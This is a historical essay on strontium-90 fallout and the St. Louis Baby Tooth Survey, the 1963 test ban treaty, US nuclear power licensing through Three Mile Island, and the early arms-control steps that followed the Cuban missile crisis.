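Fission leaves behind radioactive fragments, as Simon, Bouville and Land explain in *Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Tests and Cancer Risks*. The one that alarmed the public most was strontium-90. It loses half its radioactivity in 28 years, and it is chemically so similar to calcium that the body builds it into bone, close to the marrow that makes blood cells. Doctors feared it would cause bone cancer and leukaemia.

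A large nuclear explosion lifts fine debris into the stratosphere. Winds spread it around the world, and rain and snow gradually bring it down onto grass and soil. Cows eat the grass, and some of the strontium-90 in the debris passes into their milk. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis, estimated in its booklet *Baby Tooth Survey* that about half the strontium-90 in the human diet came from milk.

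The chemist who ran the group's tooth analyses, Harold Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, worked out how much of it ended up in a bottle-fed child's teeth:

tooth level = (*X* × 1.6 × 0.18 + *Y* × 0.8) × milk level

Both levels are amounts of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. *X* is the share of the tooth's crown that forms before birth and *Y* the share formed afterwards. A pregnant woman's whole diet contains about 1.6 times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as milk does, but only 0.18 of that level reaches the unborn child's bones and teeth. A young infant's body is much worse at keeping strontium out, so the factor after birth is 0.8. For an incisor, or front tooth, *X* is 0.32 and *Y* is 0.68, which gives a tooth level a little under two-thirds of the level in milk. Parents had reason to worry about milk in particular,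 because at the same level of contamination, tissue formed after birth took up nearly three times as much strontium-90 as tissue formed before it.

### The Baby Tooth Survey

In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in the journal *Nature* that health agencies should collect children's milk teeth and measure the radioactivity in them. The AEC had been secretly gathering human bones since the early 1950s, some of them from dead children whose parents had not consented. Milk teeth had the advantage that children shed them anyway. A tooth's crown hardly exchanges minerals with the rest of the body once it has formed, so a tooth shed at six or seven is a record of the child's diet around birth.

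The St. Louis committee began collecting teeth that December. Louise Reiss, a physician, led the volunteers, who distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores. Each child who sent in a tooth received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". A federal grant of $197,454 paid for a laboratory at Washington University. By 1970 parents had donated about 320,000 teeth. The chemists could not accurately measure one tooth on its own, so they sorted the teeth by type, place, date of birth and whether the child had been bottle-fed, then crushed each group together.

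Reiss published the first results in 1961 in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, which drew on 20,439 teeth from 1959 and 1960. Teeth and bones growing in the same surroundings took up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so researchers could measure teeth instead of bones, which they could not remove from living children. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports the first two figures below from that study, and the others are from Rosenthal. A picocurie is the amount of a substance in which about two atoms decay each minute.

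| St. Louis children born in | Strontium-90 in incisors (picocuries per gram of calcium) |
|---|---|
| Second half of 1951 | 0.188 |
| Second half of 1954 | 0.588 |
| 1956 | 2.19 |
| 1957 | 2.79 |
| 1958 | 3.46 |
| Late 1963 to early 1964 | 10.6 |

Accounts of the survey give increases from twentyfold to eightyfold, largely because the starting level was close to zero, so a small change in it greatly alters the ratio. The highest figures cannot have influenced the 1963 treaty because they depend on children born that year, who still had their milk teeth at the end of the decade. According to Alvarez and Mangano, the increase Rosenthal published in 1963 was sevenfold, for children born between 1951 and 1957.

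The survey showed that children were absorbing fallout, but it could not show whether this made any of them ill. Nobody tracked the donors' health, and pooled samples could not give an individual child's dose. One organiser had wanted to follow the children for 10 to 15 years, but this was ruled out because single teeth were too difficult to test. About a decade after the first results, Rosenthal still described the biological effects of such levels of fallout as unknown.

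Later work has not settled the question. In 2001 workers at Washington University found about 100,000 unused teeth in storage, and the university gave them to Mangano's research group. In 2011 Mangano and a colleague reported more than twice as much strontium-90 in the teeth of 20 men who had died of cancer by the age of 50 as in those of 40 healthy men. The sample was very small, nobody has repeated the study, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, rejects the group's related claims about nuclear power. Leung, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer Incidence and Childhood Residence Near the Coldwater Creek Radioactive Waste Site*, surveyed 4,209 of the original donors and found more cancer among those who had grown up near a contaminated creek. But that contamination came from uranium processing, and the study had no measurements of radioactivity in the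 donors' teeth.

The evidence of harm is stronger for iodine-131, which also travels through milk but collects in the thyroid gland and decays within weeks. The National Cancer Institute estimated in the 1990s that fallout from the Nevada tests would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers among Americans who were under 20 at the time. The wide range shows how hard it is to count the victims of a small extra risk spread over a whole population.

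### What the campaigners asked for

Scientists argued about the same difficulty in the 1950s. Linus Pauling, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, calculated that radioactive carbon from 30 megatons of tests would eventually cause 55,000 children to be born with serious defects. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, said fallout was about as dangerous to any one person as being an ounce overweight. Both could have been roughly right, because a risk too small for anyone to notice can still produce thousands of cases across billions of people and many generations. They also disagreed about whether the weapons were worth the risk, and measurements of teeth could not settle that.

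In 1957 Pauling began a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. He delivered it to the United Nations in January 1958 with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) announced itself with a full-page newspaper advertisement in November 1957. It wanted all countries to suspend testing immediately, as a first step towards disarmament.

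Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which started in February 1958 with the philosopher Bertrand Russell as its president, went much further and demanded that Britain give up its own bombs whatever other countries did. Its supporters marched each Easter between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. Women Strike for Peace began in the United States on 1 November 1961, two months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. The organisers estimated that 50,000 women left their homes and jobs for the day to demand an end to testing and the arms race. Many of them campaigned as mothers, and contaminated milk was one of their main subjects.

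American opinion shifted quickly, though it depended on what pollsters asked. In October 1956, when the Democratic candidate Adlai Stevenson was campaigning for a halt to hydrogen bomb tests, Gallup found that only about a quarter of Americans supported one. By the following spring, 63 percent supported stopping if every other country, including the Soviet Union, also stopped, but most still opposed an American halt without that condition. In late 1961, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, Americans were almost evenly divided over whether to resume tests in the atmosphere. By September 1963, about four in five approved of the test ban treaty.

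### The moratorium and the underground problem

President Eisenhower was interested in stopping tests, but his administration was divided. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, and senior Pentagon officials believed that the United States had to keep testing to stay ahead. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, asked whether better weapons were worth the country's "moral isolation". At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union, having just finished a large series of tests, announced that it was stopping. This put Washington under pressure to follow.

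That summer Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to study how to verify a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did the same. All three hurried through a last round of tests that autumn, and talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October.

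Tests in the atmosphere were easy to detect because their debris drifts across borders. An underground test might leave only a tremor, which distant instruments could record but not always distinguish from an earthquake. The Americans and British therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union at first demanded a veto over each visit, which would have let a government that cheated block inspections of its own tests.

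An American mistake made the dispute worse. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers announced that new test data showed underground explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Soviet delegates objected to reopening the question. They were right to doubt the numbers, because an Air Force office had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Burr and Montford explain that the office's work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error. Meanwhile, Teller and other opponents of a ban argued that a country could cheat by muffling an underground explosion.

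In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested replacing the veto with a fixed number of inspections a year. The two sides then argued over the number. American officials usually spoke of 20, enough to visit a fifth of the unidentified tremors, which implies about 100 a year. If inspectors chose 20 of 100 sites at random and could recognise a test site on sight, they would have about a 90 percent chance of catching a government that had hidden ten tests among the 100. With three inspections, the number Soviet negotiators usually accepted, the chance would fall to about 27 percent. Good intelligence about where to look would raise both figures, but a cautious government might hide only one test, which would lower them.

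By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, which would fall under a temporary moratorium. They had left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium to a summit in Paris that May. Two weeks before the summit, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance for an agreement was lost.

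The moratorium held for almost three years, until the Soviet Union broke it on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. President Kennedy ordered underground tests within weeks and atmospheric ones the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. At the end of 1962, Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but they got no closer. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Secrecy had also protected his bluff about missiles, so even a few inspections could have harmed the Soviet Union more than a test ban would have helped it.

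### The treaty of 1963

The negotiators avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The United States had proposed versions of this in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had refused each time. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a speech calling for better relations with the Soviet Union, which Khrushchev praised. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow the following month, and the three countries signed the treaty on 5 August. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and permits them underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country's own territory. It needed no inspectors because each government could watch for violations from outside the others' territory.

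The Joint Chiefs dropped their opposition after Kennedy promised to keep testing underground and to improve detection of violations. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

In St. Louis, the level of strontium-90 in milk fell from 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in the first half of 1964 to about 9 in 1967. The number of tests did not fall. The United States carried out about 330 before the treaty, a third of them underground, and about 700 more by 1992, all underground. Its average rose from 18 tests a year to 24. The Soviet Union carried out about 220 tests before the treaty, nearly all above ground, and nearly 500 underground after it.

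France and China refused to sign the treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until the mid-1970s, and China did so 23 times between 1964 and 1980. Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and had hoped a ban would slow proliferation. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, argues that the treaty helped a little by making tests much more expensive. But a government could sign it and still develop a bomb by testing underground, as India did in 1974.

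### How much protest achieved

Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement who once took part in it, believes protest forced governments into restraint. In *The Power of Protest*, he compares explaining that restraint without the movement to explaining civil rights laws without the civil rights movement.

The best evidence that protest influenced testing policy comes from the moratorium of 1958. The Eisenhower administration had not planned to stop testing, and Wittner says in the Waging Nonviolence interview *mass mobilization stopped nuclear war* that protest "boxed in" the administration. Eisenhower's private remarks partly support this. According to *Peace through Protest?*, Bone's review of Wittner's history, Eisenhower admitted in March 1958 that world opinion did more than even the new weapons to dictate some American policies. However, world opinion included allied governments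 and Soviet propaganda as well as marchers. Eisenhower's scientific advisers had also reported that month that the United States would be ahead in nearly every class of weapon by the end of the year, which made stopping less of a sacrifice.

Diplomacy explains the 1963 treaty better than protest does. Protest had not prevented the heavy testing of 1961 and 1962. The Americans had been offering a limited ban for four years before Khrushchev accepted one, and Soviet citizens were not free to campaign for that change. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given both leaders a reason to reduce tension. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, and the American negotiator in Moscow believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate Mao's government.

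The form of the treaty does not settle the argument either. Fear of fallout could explain why governments banned only the tests that caused it, but so could their failure to agree on inspections, because those were also the tests that anyone could detect from abroad.

Protest probably mattered most in keeping American leaders offering a ban and in helping the treaty win the two-thirds of Senate votes it needed. Barry Commoner, a biologist who helped to found the St. Louis committee, recalled that senators received piles of letters from parents who could explain what strontium-90 was. Commoner was not neutral, but the four-fifths support in the polls is consistent with his account. Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, also took a direct part in the diplomacy by carrying messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Wittner is right that histories of the treaty should include the campaigners, but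 the claim that they forced it on the leaders fits the American side much better than the Soviet one.

The movement shrank after 1963. *Nuclear Protest Movements* attributes this largely to the movement's success, because many activists thought the danger was passing. From 1965, others turned to opposing the Vietnam War. Russell, who had wanted disarmament, dismissed the treaty as a meagre half-measure.

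## Civilian nuclear power under government licence, 1953 to 1979

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American bomb tests, also controlled civilian nuclear power. In the United States, where private companies had the largest role, no private company could own a reactor until 1954, and after that a company needed one permit to build a reactor and a second to run it. The AEC had few fixed safety standards, wanted the industry to grow and sometimes kept bad news to itself. People often describe the industry as having grown up mostly unregulated, which is wrong about who could enter it but closer to the truth about safety.

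State bodies built and ran the first nuclear power stations in Britain, France and the Soviet Union, but state ownership did not guarantee strict control. For example, the Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no containment building, the thick shell around an American reactor that is meant to hold in radioactivity if the fuel melts.

### Radium water and shoe-shop X-rays

Radiation did once reach consumers with almost no regulation, but through products unrelated to nuclear power and mostly before the atomic bomb. In the 1920s Americans could buy Radithor, a tonic of radium dissolved in distilled water. Eben Byers, a rich industrialist, drank more than a thousand bottles of it. Radium settles in bone, and Byers lost most of his jaw before dying in 1932. Food and drug officials had little power over radium, so the Federal Trade Commission acted against the manufacturer over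 its advertising, only a few months before Byers died.

Shoe shops installed X-ray machines that showed customers the bones of their feet inside a new pair of shoes. About 10,000 were in use in the United States by the early 1950s, and in 1957 Pennsylvania became the first state to ban them.

According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), scientists learned soon after the discovery of X-rays and radioactivity in the 1890s that radiation could cause burns, sterility and cancer. A committee of professional societies and X-ray manufacturers set the first American limit on exposure in 1934. The limit had no legal force and covered only people who worked with radiation. In 1955 a company needed federal permission to split uranium atoms, but a shoe shop did not need it to X-ray a child's foot, because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) never gained authority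 over radium or X-ray machines.

### From state monopoly to private reactors

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a federal monopoly run by the five-member Atomic Energy Commission. Companies could work for the commission as contractors, but they could not own reactors or fissile material, and most of the technical data was secret. Uranium was scarce, and nearly all of it went into weapons.

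In his Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations on 8 December 1953, four months after the first Soviet thermonuclear test, President Eisenhower proposed that governments contribute fissile material to an international agency, which would supply it for peaceful purposes. They would contribute only a share of their material, not all of it as the Baruch Plan had required, so neither side had to disarm first.

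The offer also served American interests. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986) write in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* that the president saw American nuclear knowledge as a "wasting asset", because other countries would soon acquire it by themselves. By sharing it before then, the United States could win customers and allies.

Fear of falling behind drove the American push for nuclear power more than any shortage of electricity did. In 1953 AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" and said that if the Soviet Union won it, countries that needed energy would drift towards the Soviet side. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield proposed that the government build six large reactors, and the House of Representatives defeated their bill by only twelve votes. In that year's election campaign, the Democrats criticised Eisenhower's nuclear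 power programme as too slow, too secretive and too cautious, but not as dangerous.

Congress ended the government's monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Eisenhower signed on 30 August. Companies could now own and operate reactors, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. The Act left the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with three jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock, both historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the third job, consider the three incompatible within one organisation.

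Companies were slow to invest in nuclear power because they expected high costs and no quick profits, although the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, predicted in 1954 that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter". To attract investors, the AEC offered to do research in its laboratories, contribute to development costs and waive fuel-use charges for seven years. The first full-scale American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, was largely a government project. The AEC owned the reactor, which came from a cancelled design for an aircraft carrier. The local utility provided the site and the turbines, put $5 million towards the reactor and bought the power. The plant reached full output in December 1957.

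### What a utility had to do

A company that wanted to build a reactor first sent the Atomic Energy Commission a description of the site, the design, the safety features and the plan of operation. The commission's regulatory staff reviewed the application, and then a panel of part-time outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed it separately. The commissioners, or later a licensing board, considered both opinions and decided whether to issue a construction permit. To issue one, they needed "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at that site without undue risk to the public.

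The utility could then build the plant, but it needed an operating licence before it could load fuel. The AEC granted the licence only after deciding that the finished plant met its safety requirements. The people at the controls also had to meet federal standards, and other rules covered the handling of fissile material.

The AEC also limited how much radiation a plant could expose people to. From 1961 the limit was an average of 5 rem a year for adult workers and 0.5 rem for anyone outside the plant. A rem is a unit of dose adjusted for biological harm. To apply the second limit, the AEC assumed that someone stood at the plant's boundary all day, every day. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity they were allowed to put into water and less than 1 percent of what they were allowed to put into the air.

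The average wait for a permit to build a nuclear plant grew from about a year in 1965 to more than eighteen months in 1970, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. OpenAI needed no comparable permit to release ChatGPT in 2022.

### Where control was light

The AEC judged each application separately because it had few general engineering standards to apply. This was partly unavoidable, since designs differed greatly and nobody yet knew how well steel would last inside a power reactor or how some of the materials would react with water. But the commission also feared driving investors away. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 the great hazard was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

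The Fermi reactor showed how this could affect a decision. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The AEC refused to give the report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC only if that committee kept it secret. Strauss told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking before the AEC had decided whether to grant the permit.

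That August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. They called it "conditional" because the company would have to settle the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit in such circumstances, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. Labour unions challenged the permit, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. According to Holl and colleagues, some of the fuel melted in October 1966, two months after the reactor first produced electricity. The accident did not cause a serious release of radioactivity.

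The second licence, which a utility needed to operate a reactor, was supposed to protect the public if a safety problem remained unsolved. But by the time a utility applied for it, most of the money had been spent, and a refusal would have left the utility with a plant it could not use. The AEC was more willing to assume that safety problems would be solved than that companies would build reactors.

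By the late 1960s, manufacturers were selling plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although nobody had operated one much larger than 200. Even after a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay keeps heating its fuel, so a plant that loses its cooling water needs an emergency supply to keep the fuel from melting. In 1966 the AEC's advisers realised that in a large reactor the melting fuel might break through the containment building. From then on, public safety depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested.

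Tests of emergency reactor cooling in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 went badly. Researchers heated a model core 9 inches long, let the water drain through a break and injected an emergency supply. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed in important ways from a real reactor, whose core was 12 feet long, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. The AEC nevertheless tried to keep the results quiet, even from Congress, while its staff prepared temporary rules. When the news came out, the commission had to hold 135 days of hearings, which led to small but important changes.

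Walker and Wellock also credit the regulatory staff with demanding high standards and imposing requirements that the industry opposed. The regulator seems to have had real power but often been reluctant to use it when this meant delay. It was also understaffed. Between 1965 and 1970, its staff grew by about 50 percent while its caseload grew by about 600 percent.

### The Brookhaven study and the cap on liability

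Before investing, companies wanted to know who would pay for a disaster. Congress asked the Atomic Energy Commission to estimate the harm one could do, and Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared the study. The commission published it in 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*. The study assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, smaller than those utilities ordered a decade later. In the worst case, the reactor would lose its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment would fail. The study estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage.

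Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, explains that the AEC polled experts, who put the chance of this at around one in a million for each year that a reactor ran. The commission conceded that no one would ever know the exact figure.

A 1965 update raised the worst case to about 45,000 deaths because reactors had become larger. A contractor also tried to calculate the odds of a major accident from the little operating experience available, but could show only that one was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors running, that would allow up to two a year. Another method gave odds so low that the staff considered them useless. The AEC did not publish the update until 1973, when a lawyer for opponents of nuclear power threatened to sue.

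Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other industry but less than 1 percent of the $7 billion in damage that Brookhaven estimated for the worst case. General Electric warned that it would stop work on the Dresden plant near Chicago if Congress did not help. In September 1957 the Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for any one accident at $560 million. In Brookhaven's worst case, that would have covered 8 percent of the damage unless Congress voted more.

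According to Johnson (1990), in *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act*, a congressional official proposed the $500 million as a compromise between unlimited cover and none. The figure was not based on any calculation of risk. The Act helped potential victims, since a bankrupt utility might have paid them much less. But it also relieved companies of most of the cost of a catastrophe, which weakened one of their reasons to prevent one. Holifield at first opposed the Act as a subsidy but later defended it.

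The same law strengthened licensing. Senator Clinton Anderson, angry about the Fermi permit, added clauses that required a public hearing on every reactor application and made the advisory committee's reports public. The AEC disliked these clauses but accepted them to get the insurance. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's cover with contributions from reactor owners, and in 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the cap on liability.

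### Orders, cancellations and the reactors running now

Commercial nuclear power spread slowly at first. Two of the earliest commercial plants, Dresden in Illinois and Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, started up in 1960. In 1963 General Electric offered a utility in New Jersey a complete plant, Oyster Creek, for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them before they stopped. Orders surged, helped also by concern about air pollution from coal.

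The table groups yearly figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors licensed to operate at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1964 | 22 | 0 | 13 |
| 1965–1968 | 72 | 0 | 13 |
| 1969–1971 | 44 | 0 | 22 |
| 1972–1974 | 108 | 16 | 55 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 70 |
| 1979–2003 | 0 | 71 | 104 |

The number of reactors in operation did not rise during the rush of orders in the late 1960s, because each reactor took years to build. The delay gave regulators and opponents time to act before most of the new plants were running.

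The boom ended before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which is often blamed for ending it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities had already postponed 70 reactors by September 1974. By the end of 1978 they had cancelled 53 and had ordered only 13 in the previous four years. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and inflation made it expensive to borrow for plants that took many years to build. Longer licensing and new safety requirements also added to the cost, so regulation was one of several causes of the decline.

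In 1962 the AEC predicted that nuclear plants might supply up to half of American electricity by 2000, but they supplied about 20 percent. The United States had 94 reactors in March 2026, with an average age of about 44 years, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear explained U.S. nuclear industry*. All but two had received their construction permits by 1979.

Counts of the world's nuclear power reactors in early 2026 range from 404, a figure that WISE (2026) reports, to 442 in the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. The counts differ mainly in whether they include reactors that have stood idle for years, most of them in Japan. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), 94 percent of the reactors begun in the past decade use Chinese or Russian designs.

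### The split of 1974 and Three Mile Island

Soon after the Fermi dispute, Congress considered separating the AEC's promotion of nuclear power from its safety regulation. Congressional staff advised against the split, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit experts. By the early 1970s the AEC had lost much of the public's trust. In 1971 a federal court ruled that it had made "a mockery" of a new law on environmental reviews. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that year, told the industry that the AEC would act as a referee rather than an ally.

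Supporters of nuclear power also came to favour a split, because they hoped a separate agency would license plants faster. In October 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. Its safety work went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, and its research and weapons work went to another agency.

The NRC inherited a study of accident risk led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen's team traced how failures of individual parts could combine and estimated the chance of each sequence. The 1974 draft put the chance of a core melting at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year, much higher than the one-in-a-million figure the AEC had expected the study to confirm. But the team expected most such accidents to do limited harm. The main dangers were small leaks and human mistakes, not the large pipe break that designers had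 planned for.

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The instruments did not show this clearly, and when the emergency cooling came on as designed, the operators reduced it to a trickle. About half the core melted. Similar faults had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the warning.

By then, American reactors had run for roughly 540 reactor-years, judging by the Energy Information Administration's yearly counts. If the odds of a core melting were one in a million per reactor-year, the chance of it happening in that time would have been about one in 1,900. If the odds were one in 17,000, the chance would have been about 3 percent. One accident cannot establish the true rate, but it makes the older figure of one in a million very hard to believe.

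The containment held, and less than 20 curies of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. About 144,000 people left the area, partly because officials feared for several days that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. By Johnson's account, compensated losses came to about $28 million, far below the cap. For the first time, a survey found more Americans opposed to building new reactors than in favour.

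After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for nearly a year. It tightened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at every site, set up an office to study faults across the industry and required evacuation plans for the area within 10 miles of a plant. Over the following nine years, it licensed more than 40 reactors.

Complaints about slow licensing have since returned. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform the NRC, up to the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and a later executive order from President Trump.

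### Reactors abroad and the spread of the bomb

Atoms for Peace also sent nuclear technology overseas. By 1961 the United States had signed 14 agreements on power reactors and 38 on research reactors, with 37 countries and West Berlin. Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments and medical materials, not electricity. In 1956 the AEC offered 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for reactors abroad. If highly enriched, this would have been enough for 800 bombs by the IAEA's measure, though early exports were mostly fuel enriched to 20 percent or less. The agreements included safeguards to check that buyers were not diverting material to weapons.

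The IAEA, which Eisenhower had proposed, opened in Vienna on 1 October 1957, after long negotiations with the Soviet Union over safeguards. It never became the large fuel bank he had described in his speech. The United States generally preferred to deal with each country directly, because this gave it more influence. The IAEA's founding statute required it both to promote nuclear energy and to check that its help did not serve military purposes, a combination much like the AEC's. It began wider inspections later, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

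India showed that a country could use civilian nuclear supplies to make a nuclear explosive. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water it needed, and India promised to use both peacefully. Indian scientists extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in a 1974 nuclear test, which their government called a peaceful explosion.

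In a 2009 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued that India was part of a pattern. He examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries that received more civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argued that aid trains scientists and provides equipment, which makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable when a crisis comes.

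In the same journal in 2017, Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, challenged the wider belief that nuclear energy leads to weapons. He found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb than countries without them. Such programmes add technical ability, but they also attract foreign attention and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. In 1976, for example, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant after the United States threatened to withhold support for its power reactors.

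The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of them for research and training, while Miller looked at power programmes. Neither study can fully separate the effects of civilian nuclear work from a government's motives for pursuing it. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help, which would produce Fuhrmann's pattern even if the help made little difference. Miller's result does not prove that there is no effect, since fewer than thirty governments have ever seriously pursued the bomb, and a real effect could be hard to detect among so few.

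The most important difference between the cases seems to be what the supplier provided. Research reactors, training and above all the means to enrich uranium or extract plutonium bring a country closer to a bomb. A power station that runs on imported fuel contributes much less to this, and the supplier can withhold the fuel.

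## How the nuclear race became more stable, and how far, 1962 to 2026

Most historians think the United States and the Soviet Union came closest to nuclear war in October 1962. Over the next thirty years the two governments set up a hotline between their capitals, wrote most of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, limited their missiles and finally destroyed thousands of them. They also kept building weapons for most of that time. The world had about 35,000 warheads in 1964, and *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates the 1986 peak at about 70,300.

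### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

On 16 October 1962 advisers showed President Kennedy U-2 photographs of Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. At first, most wanted to bomb the sites. Kennedy instead ordered the navy to stop further shipments of weapons, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles back. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

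Neither leader wanted a war, but neither fully controlled his forces. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day, American sailors dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member's later account, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo, but a fellow officer calmed him down. American planners also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons, which the troops might have used against an invasion.

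During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and historians still argue about whether this made Khrushchev back down. Despite this advantage, Kennedy was not convinced that he could attack safely, because even a few surviving Soviet missiles could have destroyed American cities. The crisis made both governments more careful about confronting each other, but Soviet officials also took it as another reason to build more missiles. Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, warned an American negotiator soon afterwards that the Soviet Union would not let itself be caught in that position again.

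The two leaders had found it hard even to exchange messages. A long letter from Khrushchev on 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, and two days later Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on Radio Moscow to save time.

Both governments had suggested better communications earlier in 1962, but only as part of much larger disarmament plans, according to the official history in the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021). That December the United States proposed treating the idea separately, and the two sides signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963. The hotline linked teleprinters, not telephones, by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language.

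The hotline agreement limited no weapons and needed no inspectors, because either side could check the line by using it. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward". During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, American officials used the hotline to prevent Soviet leaders from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. In *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, the arms control analyst Woolf (2026) treats the hotline and the 1963 partial test ban as the first steps on a path that the Cuban crisis had opened.

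### Kennedy's forecast and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Kennedy warned of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries in the 1970s. Only about seven had nuclear weapons at the end of that decade, and nine had them in 2026. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, but South Africa dismantled its own before admitting in 1993 to having had them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons when the Soviet Union broke up, and all three agreed to return them to Russia. Ukraine was the last to agree, in 1994, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

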